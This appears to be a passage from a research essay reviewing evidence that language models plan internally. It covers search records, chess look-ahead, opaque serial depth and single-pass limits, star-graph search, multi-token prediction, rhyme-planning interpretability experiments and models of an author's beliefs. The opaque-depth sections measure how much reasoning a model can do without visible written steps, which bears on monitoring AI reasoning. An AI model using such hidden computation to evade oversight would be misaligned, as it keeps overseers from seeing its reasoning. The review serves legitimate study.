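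Lehnert and colleagues then had the smallest Sokoban network write many searches for each training puzzle, and trained it further on those that were shorter than A-star's and led to an optimal solution. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7 percent of the puzzles optimally, and its search records were 26.8 percent shorter than A-star's. The improvement came partly from selecting successful searches, not from imitation alone.

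In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model on written-out searches for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The searches included dead ends and backtracking. The model solved more problems than one trained only on the steps of the best solution.

A network that continues such a record is part of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since the network and the text together list options, score them and pick the best. But the text holds the list and the scores, so each forward pass only has to supply the next small step, such as finding the lowest total so far. To predict the answer without a record, the network has to do whatever part of the search it needs in its internal computation. Most human writing is closer to an answer than to a search record. For example, the letter about the library includes the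 objection its author decided to concede, but not the ones she considered and dropped.

Writing out the searches also made the sequences 10 to 100 times longer, and the length of these records may grow exponentially with the length of the best plan.

### A model of the world without a planner

To plan, a system needs to represent what its actions do and have a way to choose among them. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) show that a network can learn what actions do from sequences generated without a goal. They generated random actions in five simple settings, including one where a gripper stacks blocks. The network had to predict whether each action was possible, given the earlier actions. For example, the gripper can't pick up a block while it is holding another.

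After training, the researchers tested which facts the network predicted would hold after each action, such as whether block A was on block B. They could do this because they had added special actions to the training data that were possible only if a given fact was true. They used the results to list the conditions and effects of every action, and an ordinary planning program used this list to solve new problems. With lists taken from standard transformers trained on short sequences, the program solved all the test problems in four of the settings and 98 percent in the fifth.

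Those standard transformers were much less reliable than the compiled list. On sequences longer than those in training, they got every action right in only 24 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the setting and the design. The compiled list did better because it applies the same rules at any length. Changing how the network's attention works also solved most of the problem.

In this experiment, the planning program does the search, and whoever gives it a problem supplies the goal. The researchers didn't check whether the network also contained a planner, but training on random actions does not favor developing one. Extracting a good plan with the help of a predictor therefore doesn't show that the predictor plans. The training task also differed from ordinary text prediction because the data labelled impossible actions as impossible, which ordinary text seldom does.

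### From chess to text

The chess results best fit a network that relies mainly on learned patterns and adds a few steps of look-ahead in positions that need it. This resembles the mix of habits and a small searcher in the quadratic version of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model. The look-ahead is part of how the network predicts, since disturbing it changes the output. But it competes with patterns such as the preference for safety, and it probably isn't a full comparison of plans. For step 4 of the argument, this means that training on a planner's output can produce a network with only part of the planner's machinery.

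Chess may exaggerate how much look-ahead a text predictor would learn. Every target for Leela's policy network summarises a whole tree search, while most words in a letter depend on grammar and habit. Jenner and colleagues say that chess might favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Leela's network can also store information about a future move at the square where the piece will land, because that square is already part of the input, whereas a language model has no such place for a future word.

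Text also gives a network less information about the author's search. ChessBench has a value for every legal move, including the bad ones, but a letter contains only the words the author chose. Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of a similar difference in chess data, using networks with 9 million parameters. Networks trained only on Stockfish's best moves solved 65.7 percent of the puzzles, and those trained on the value of every move solved 83.3 percent. They attribute most of this gap to the number of examples, since a position has one best move but about thirty legal ones. Stockfish also makes few mistakes, while a network that predicts human authors must allow for theirs.

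On the other hand, predicting text could lead a network to learn more search than predicting chess moves does. Leela's policy network has to choose its move in a single forward pass, while a language model gets a new pass for every token. The language model can therefore spread its work on one decision over a whole sentence, and it can write down intermediate steps if the text it is continuing contains them.

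The chess networks are least informative about goals. Nearly every position in their training data came with moves or values aimed at winning, so a network could have that one criterion built into its weights. A language model has to infer from each text what its author wants, and the next author may want the opposite. None of these experiments tests whether one network can look ahead for players with different aims. The games of Horde are a possible exception, because the goal changed there, and the network came last.

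## How much planning fits into the prediction of one token

The resident who wrote to the council about the library may have spent an hour choosing which objection to concede. A language model predicts each token of the letter in one forward pass, which has the same number of layers whether the next token is an obvious "the" or the result of an hour's thought.

Each layer works on all the tokens so far at once, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears in the top layer can't go back to the bottom layer, except through the output token. A longer text therefore lets the network do more work in parallel, but it hardly lengthens the chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Planning often needs such a chain. For example, a chess player can't choose her second move until she has considered the reply to her first.

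Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the length of this chain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations on the longest path between one readable token and the next. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as 10 operations, because a machine can add them in pairs, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on. The count is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

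Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network stores for each token in a layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, a d of 4,096 and a text of 65,536 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,860. Doubling the text length adds only 60. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and reads them back, the chain can become about 1,000 times as long. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

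### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute everything these transformers can. Each gate in such a circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and checks whether the count is above or below a threshold. Longer texts may need more gates, but the depth stays the same. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

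Many problems that a person would solve step by step probably lie outside this class. Examples are following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps and finding out whether a route connects two places on a large map, though *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that the map example rests on a common conjecture. Under similar conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve Markov decision problems in general. Those are the planning problems that Baker and colleagues' model of an observer solves for every goal it considers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

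Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge two important limitations of the theorem. It applies only when the input is long enough, so we can't use it to work out how many swaps of the cups a real network can follow. It is also mainly about exact solutions, whereas log loss rewards a predictor for being roughly right.

Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show how much a transformer gains from the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of n tokens:

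- About log n written tokens add little.
- About n are enough to follow the cups, because the network can write down where the ball is after each swap, and each pass then has to deal with only one swap.
- About n² are enough to decide whether one place can be reached from another on a map of one-way streets.
- If the number may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

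The last three results assume a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

A network learning to predict the resident's letter can't add notes of its own, and the letter doesn't include the hour of thought behind it. So the single-pass limit is the relevant one for most human writing.

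### Searching many routes at once

A few layers can still do a lot of search if the network explores many routes in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next point on a route, given a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal. The networks that learned the task kept a set of reachable points for each point, and each layer merged these sets.

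Suppose two roads leave town A. One goes to B and then through C, D, E, F, G, H and I to J. The other goes to P and then through Q, R, S, T, U, V and W to X. The goal is J. In the ideal case, the sets for B and P grow like this:

| Layer | Reachable from B | Reachable from P | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Q | 1 |
| 2 | C, D | Q, R | 2 |
| 3 | C to F | Q to T | 4 |
| 4 | C to J | Q to X | 8 |

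In the third layer, B's set already contains C and D, and the network adds D's set, which contains E and F. In the fourth, it adds F's set, which contains G to J. The goal is now in B's set but not in P's, so the network outputs "B". The network updates the sets of all the other towns at the same time, including towns that turn out not to matter. Following the road one town per layer would have taken eight layers. With ten layers, the doubling method could cover 512 steps.

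This is arguably planning in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since the network compares two first moves by whether they lead to the goal. But the method needs a place to store each town's set. The list of roads provides one, as the chessboard does for Leela's network, but a letter doesn't.

Saparov and colleagues identified the method by changing the connections between tokens one at a time and tracing what information each connection carried. Merging explained the answers in almost all the examples they analysed. The sets didn't always double in size, probably because the training problems didn't require it.

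Whether a network learned to search depended heavily on its training examples. In maps with randomly placed roads, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on those maps did badly on longer routes. A network trained on equal numbers of problems at every distance up to 20 steps, with maps designed to rule out shortcuts, became nearly perfect.

Learning also became harder as the maps grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each map size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero. On maps with 31 points, larger networks didn't learn to search with noticeably less training. Letting the networks write out their search reduced the number of layers they needed, but larger maps remained hard. All these networks were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers accept that much larger ones might do better.

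### How many steps training discovers

In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested much larger models on a simpler kind of map, called a star graph. Several roads of equal length leave a central point, and each passes through a chain of villages. The model gets a list of the links, the centre and the last village on one road, and has to name the first village on that road without writing anything else. The roads look alike from the centre, so a model that doesn't trace the links along the road can only guess.

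The researchers trained each model on roads of a single length and scored only its final answer. They counted a length as solved if the model clearly beat chance for at least one number of roads.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest road solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
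| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

OpenAI doesn't let the public fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven may be an underestimate for that model. The larger models handled many more roads than the small transformer, but not much longer ones. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help with longer roads either.

Models that had learned a strategy on shorter roads could use it on roads of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on roads of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Early in training, a model learns to name any village next to the centre. It can only improve on that by tracing the whole road, because tracing four steps out of six doesn't lower the loss at all. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that gradient descent might miss search algorithms for this reason.

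The small transformer's attention followed the road from the last village to the centre, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. The fine-tuned models' errors fit the same method. When a road was too long for them, they often named a village on the correct road but too far from the centre, as if they had run out of steps on the way back.

The difficulty almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route backwards from the goal. The models learned to solve roads of 20 steps in 20 training updates. Each written step only requires looking up the village that leads to the current one. The researchers also taught the small transformer with written steps and then gradually removed them. When there were only two roads, it could then trace six steps internally, twice as many as it had learned to trace without written steps.

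Bachmann and Nagarajan had earlier reported, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, that transformers fail completely on star graphs. Their networks had to write the whole route from the centre, and at each step of training they were shown the correct villages so far. The route can continue in only one way after the first village, so the networks could look up every later village and guess the first. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first village and included shorter roads, which explains part of the difference in results.

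Training on mixed distances, as Saparov and colleagues did, also avoids the all-or-nothing problem. A network that can trace one step gets the easiest problems right, and each further step it learns to trace lets it solve a few more. Xu and colleagues report that small transformers trained this way can plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly.

Although ordinary text also mixes easy and hard inferences, it is probably more like the randomly placed roads. Most words depend on only a step or two of inference, so deep look-ahead would rarely lower the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found little sign of even two-step reasoning after training on general text. The models had to follow a link from one person to another and then give the second person's birth year, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion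 tokens, did noticeably better than chance. They were right about half the time, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first.

### Training a network to predict several tokens at once

The training objective can also affect whether a network learns to plan. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks with extra outputs, so that at each position the network had to predict two or more of the following tokens instead of one. After training, they used only the next-token output, so the extra outputs didn't give the network more depth when it answered.

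Networks trained in the ordinary way stayed at 50 percent accuracy on star graphs with two roads, however many examples they saw. Networks trained to predict two tokens reached 100 percent with half a million examples. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent on Countdown, the number game used in *Stream of Search*, but from 10.4 to 87.5 percent on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a formula.

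Predicting several tokens ahead makes it harder for a model to rely on looking up the next village, but Huang and colleagues show that this can't fully explain why the method helps. They also used maps that fork at every point, where the previous village doesn't determine the next. Ordinary training made some progress on these maps, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings.

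An analysis of a simplified two-layer network explains the advantage of predicting an extra token. On a route from the centre through one village to the goal, the second token to predict is the goal, which the prompt already names. The extra output therefore trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then look up the village that leads there. In ordinary training, the learning signals for the two layers are entangled, and the network doesn't learn this method.

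Some developers already train models this way, including DeepSeek for its V3 model. Whether training finds a network that plans (step 4 of the argument) can therefore depend on how predictions are scored, even with the same text and the same number of layers.

### Leading models without written reasoning

Measuring how much leading models can work out in a single pass is harder on more varied tasks. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one approach. A model answers maths problems immediately, and the researcher estimates how long people take on problems that the model has a 50 percent chance of solving. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated the human times.

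*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives such an estimate for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The result depends heavily on which tests are included. According to the post's reply to a reader, adding three hypothetical sets of problems that take people 32, 64 and 128 hours, and assuming Astra fails them all, would lower the estimate to 60 minutes, with a range from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. Astra also did badly on some shorter tests, including Sudoku. The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of the number of dependent steps, since a model may already know what a person would have to work out.

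Astra may also have more depth than earlier models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) repeated a claim that it uses "recurrent depth", which means running some layers several times before each token. OpenAI researchers criticised the reporting. Sebastian Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation, just as adding ordinary layers does. OpenAI's chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

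Other designs would remove the limit almost entirely. If a network feeds its internal activations back into its first layer instead of a token, each round lengthens the chain of computation. None of that chain has to appear as text, so the network could do a great deal of planning between two words.

### Thinking in order to predict, or predicting someone's thinking

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by copying their written reasoning, and he illustrated the question with two ways of getting a forecast. If a news report describes a strike and breaks off before the result, a user could have the model continue either the report or a text in which an analyst thinks through, step by step, how the strike will end. If the analyst's forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying the kinds of reasoning steps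 that people write down, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

Christiano thought that continuing a report directly and imitating people's reasoning steps would each be better in some ways. A model that continues the report directly can use unspoken knowledge of how news stories tend to go, which no analyst has. But he expected imitating people's reasoning steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. He thought the steps would add only a tiny amount of computation for a predictor near the limit of what is possible.

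The results on depth suggest that written steps could stay useful for longer than this on problems with many dependent steps. If the standard conjectures are right, no amount of training can replace written steps on large enough problems.

When a network writes out its planning, as in the search records that Lehnert and colleagues used, each forward pass has to do much less, so the network may plan very little within any one pass.

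### What this means for predicting the resident

A network that replayed the resident's hour of thought before the first word of the letter would have to go through the possible objections, the replies and the abandoned drafts in a single pass. It could do some of this in parallel, perhaps estimating how easy each of several common objections is to answer, much as the sets of reachable towns grow side by side. But it would have trouble with a long series of drafts, each responding to problems in the one before.

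The network also gains less from trying, since cost is a likely objection in such letters anyway. Once the letter mentions £9,000, the text itself shows which objection the resident chose. The network may lose several bits on the tokens that reveal the choice, but it can then predict the rest more easily.

Step 2 may therefore be right about exact prediction without showing much about what a network does on a particular token. If the author's reasoning is too long for one pass, the network can predict that token with a higher loss. But a short plan can fit. The chess networks look a few moves ahead in a single pass, and a poet who chooses words to set up a rhyme may need to look only one line ahead.

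## Whether language models plan ahead in the text they predict

When a language model writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could settle on a word like "rabbit" first and write the line to lead up to it. Both methods could produce the same couplet. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have examined its activations before the second line begins, and changed them to see how the line changes.

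### Why next-token training can reward look-ahead

Some words depend on the word after them. "Someone who handles financial records is…" should continue with "an" if the next word is "accountant" and with "a" if it is "bookkeeper". A predictor that uses only how common the two articles are might give "an" a probability of 10 percent, and would lose 3.3 bits if "an" came next. A predictor that assigns 80 percent to "accountant" and 20 percent to "bookkeeper" would give "an" 80 percent and lose only 0.3 bits. A predictor could also reach 80 percent without forecasting the noun, by storing the fact that "an" tends to follow mentions of financial records.

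Log loss can reward look-ahead in a second way, because a transformer predicting a word can draw on activations it computed at earlier tokens. Training lowers the total loss over the text, so gradient descent favours an activation at the end of the first line if it helps predict a word eight tokens later, even if it doesn't help predict the next word.

This second effect only gives a network a reason to prepare early. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the network both to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits it, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would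 be forward planning alone.

Backward planning often improves a network's predictions only slightly. If a network fails to predict "an" during training, the text still contains "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of lowering the loss. The way people write may also limit the benefit. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) suggests that writers plan a few words ahead, write them and plan again, and that models learn the traces this leaves in text. This concerns wording, though, and the resident who wrote to the council presumably planned the argument much further ahead.

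### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like the one about financial records to models from the Qwen3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

To see how, the researchers broke the activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as accounting. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". When the researchers switched such features off, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse on the "an" cases. When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the model did much better, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference where the right answer was "a", which a model can get right by defaulting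 to "a".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on words they could not have memorized. The researchers created 500 artificial tokens and varied only the component that marks whether a word begins with a vowel sound. When the models translated a Chinese sentence containing one of these tokens into English, their preference moved from "a" to "an" as the component changed. Kim and Lee also report that the models forecast the coming word and use its sound to choose the article. These models are smaller than the Qwen model that succeeded at the other task. Perhaps smaller models can succeed here because the Chinese sentence already contains the noun.

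### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning over a longer distance comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to continue a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation with 30 million features. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features active at the newline token that ends the first line, although they had expected to find that the model had improvised. Before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes with "it", which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

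The second network is only an approximation, so the researchers tested the idea by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. It wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the "like a" comparison that suits a rabbit. When they suppressed the features for both words and inserted one for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other token had no effect.

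They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some other lines were strained, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

This is strong evidence that a representation formed before the line can shape the whole line, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or their method missed the planned words. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample, since the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

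### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can find a future word in a network's activations even if the network isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict the number five steps ahead, but the model only has to add two each time. A network can also contain the information it needs to plan and not use it. When asked to complete a story in which four of five dogs leave, the smaller Qwen models could calculate that one was left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog" instead of "there is 1 dog".

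In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui compared the two kinds of evidence. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from the activations at the newline, about eight tokens before it. To check that these activations held more than accumulated context, they compared these probes with others at the first word of the second line. The newline probes' advantage grew with model size. In Google's Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models had a clear advantage.

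The researchers then used patching to test whether the models used this information. They had a model continue a couplet whose first line ended in "fright", but replaced the activations at one token with those from a version ending in "fear". If the rhyme depends on the activations at that token, the second line should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer.

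| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the newline. In its early layers, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line was enough to change the rhyme. From around layer 30, changing the rhyme required replacing the activations at the newline instead. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. The other models continued to rely on the last word, even though in two of them, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the newline. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines for patching, but such a small sample doesn't easily explain the difference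 between 67 percent in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 percent in any other model.

Patching shows that inserted activations can change the output, but Ma and Rui say more work is needed to tell whether the model normally uses the stored rhyme. Suppressing a feature, as in the rabbit experiment, tests that more directly. A negative result applies only to the place and method tested. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six standard methods of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all of them failed. Inserting single features worked, but only at the last token before the rhyme word. An early version of the paper presented this as a replication of the rabbit experiment. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reported that the same change at the newline has no effect in the two small models he tested.

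### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

A model that relies on the last word of the first line may still be planning ahead. It could look back at that word before writing each new one, and so steer towards the rhyme throughout the second line without storing a plan at the newline. The words in the middle of the second line are better evidence of whether it plans.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied rhyming in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by averaging its activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracting the average for another rhyme, and adding the difference to the activations at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This is consistent with Ma and Rui's later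 patching results, since they didn't test Gemma2.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the remaining words in the second line had been leading up to the rhyme, the model should still tend to produce it. All the models did so more often than chance. After steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. The topic of the first line can't explain this, because steering doesn't change the first line.

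Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which in the larger models often changed the rhyme. Then, while still steering the model towards the new rhyme, they had it supply the last word of either the second line it had written under the change or its original second line. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the new line was no better a setup for that rhyme. In most couplets, the model did little planning when it began the second line and retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end.

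The two studies used different tests, and Maar and colleagues count any effect above chance. But both found that much of the activity comes late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme information mattered mostly towards the end. In a minority of Qwen couplets, a feature for a word became active just before a phrase leading to that word, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Most likely, many models plan the last few words of a line and fewer plan the whole line.

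### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Writing couplets requires looking ahead in a way that most text doesn't. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on continuations of general text. The probes became less accurate with each step ahead, and for the token eight places ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency. The models may have stored information about later tokens in a form that a simple probe can't detect, but such information was much easier to find in verse.

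Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the planning horizon without a probe. They compressed a network's activations into a small set of codes, one for its work on the prompt and one for its state just before each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between codes, which is how many bits knowing one saves in describing the other. Mutual information is zero if two codes are independent, and 1 bit if they always match and each has two equally likely values.

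The researchers trained small networks on two artificial tasks. When the networks continued sentences from an invented grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. When they wrote out a route across a map, the information about later steps stayed high. On short routes, the prompt's code held more information about the second stop than about the first, which would make sense if the network worked backwards from the goal.

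Each map had two correct routes and a decoy. When a network had written one correct route, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much its earlier activations revealed about the other correct route and about the decoy. The activations revealed 7.6 times as much about the other correct route as about the decoy on short routes, where the network got 92 percent right, and 1.45 times as much on long ones, where it got 60 percent right. Training networks to predict several tokens at once did not consistently change these results.

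A ratio above 1 shows that information about the unused route is present, but not that the network compared the two routes. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that such a signal could also come from a representation of the map itself, or from the method used to read the activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used ordinary web text, but only to find where a network stores information about the next tokens. Most of that information was in the last layers and at the most recent tokens.

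A model can aim for a word further ahead if the prompt specifies that word. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to write, for instance, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to 10 words, the model's sentences were almost always the right length. At 24 words, it typically missed by fewer than four. The model has to put the given word in the right position, but it doesn't have to work out which word to end on.

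### Predicting a poet and writing a poem

In all the couplet experiments, the model was writing the second line. During training, it has to predict a line that somebody else wrote, so "rabbit" is only a forecast of how that line will end. If the poet's line begins "His hunger was a powerful", a good predictor has to abandon that forecast. When the model writes the line itself, the forecast can help make itself come true, because "rabbit" makes "like a" more likely, which then makes "rabbit" more likely.

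Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond prediction, so the rabbit experiment can't show that prediction alone produces this behaviour. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence because they also tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. Steering at the newline worked in the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B too. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the measures of planning, so later training may strengthen an ability that prediction has already produced. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning further encourages planning, because a model that learns from its own output must continue from a badly chosen "a".

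For step 4 of the argument, this is evidence that training on text can produce networks that compute a later word and use it to choose earlier ones. "Rabbit" and "habit" are the closest these experiments come to a set of options, but nobody has shown that the model computes a line for each and compares them. The target word also depends on the first line, so a different couplet would produce a different target. Measurements of look-ahead can't settle whether aiming at a word for the length of one line counts as pursuing a goal.

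## Evidence that language models represent an author's beliefs and goals

Representing the author can help a model predict text, because different people would continue the same opening differently. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas gave an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Andreas described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When he said instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect.

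### Andreas's hypothesis

Andreas claims that language models, when predicting text, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and other people in the text. He also claims that these representations affect the model's output the way a writer's state of mind affects what she writes. He defines a belief as a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does.

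He models writing in three steps. A population supplies a writer with some beliefs and desires, the writer forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to a text. The probability of a text is then

P(text) = Σ P(beliefs, desires) · P(intention | beliefs, desires) · P(text | intention)

with the sum running over everything the reader can't see. A language model is trained only on the texts, so it has to infer the rest.

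To show that a network can represent an author's beliefs, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe only the statements on list A, a third believe only those on list B, and the rest believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements that its author believes. Suppose each list has 16 statements, with none in common. On an article by an author who believes only list A, a predictor that ignores authorship has a loss of 5 bits per statement, or 50 in total. A predictor that infers the author as it reads has a total loss of less than 42 bits, because after five statements from list A, an author who believes only that list is already 32 times as likely as one who believes both.

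Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote them. A probe then identified the author's type from the activations at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. No method could do much better if each token is one statement and the lists are equally long, because one in 16 authors who believe both lists will take their first five statements from a single list by chance. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A articles, 89 percent of what it wrote was of type A. The representation therefore affected the output, even though the network was trained only to predict. Andreas doesn't regard the whole network as an agent with beliefs, because its next article may contradict the last one.

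He also surveys work on real text. In a 2021 study he co-authored, probes recovered the states of objects from the activations of pretrained language models with up to 97 percent accuracy. After the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that the models track the situation a text describes, but weaker evidence that they track what a person believes, because people's beliefs in these texts hardly ever differ from the actual situation.

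### The skill of chess players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a property of authors that is easier to check, the skill of chess players. He trained two transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The records included neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings. Estimating the players' skill should still improve the predictions, because beginners and masters often choose different moves in the same position.

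Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. On the larger network, which has 50 million parameters, the probe was right 90.5 percent of the time. The probe could have learned to judge skill itself from information about the moves in the activations, so Karvonen trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, where it was right 69.3 percent of the time. Only the difference between the two figures is evidence that the network learned something about skill. The difference was less striking when the probe had to predict the rating itself, partly because most of the players had similar ratings. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random weights.

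To test whether the network's estimate of skill affects its moves, Karvonen took the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and in 2,000 between weak ones, and used it to shift the network's activations. Maar and colleagues later steered rhymes in the same way. Shifting the activations towards low skill cut the network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. More than 98 percent of its moves were still legal, so it hadn't simply stopped working. Subtler damage could also make it play worse, but wouldn't explain why shifting the activations the other way made it play better.

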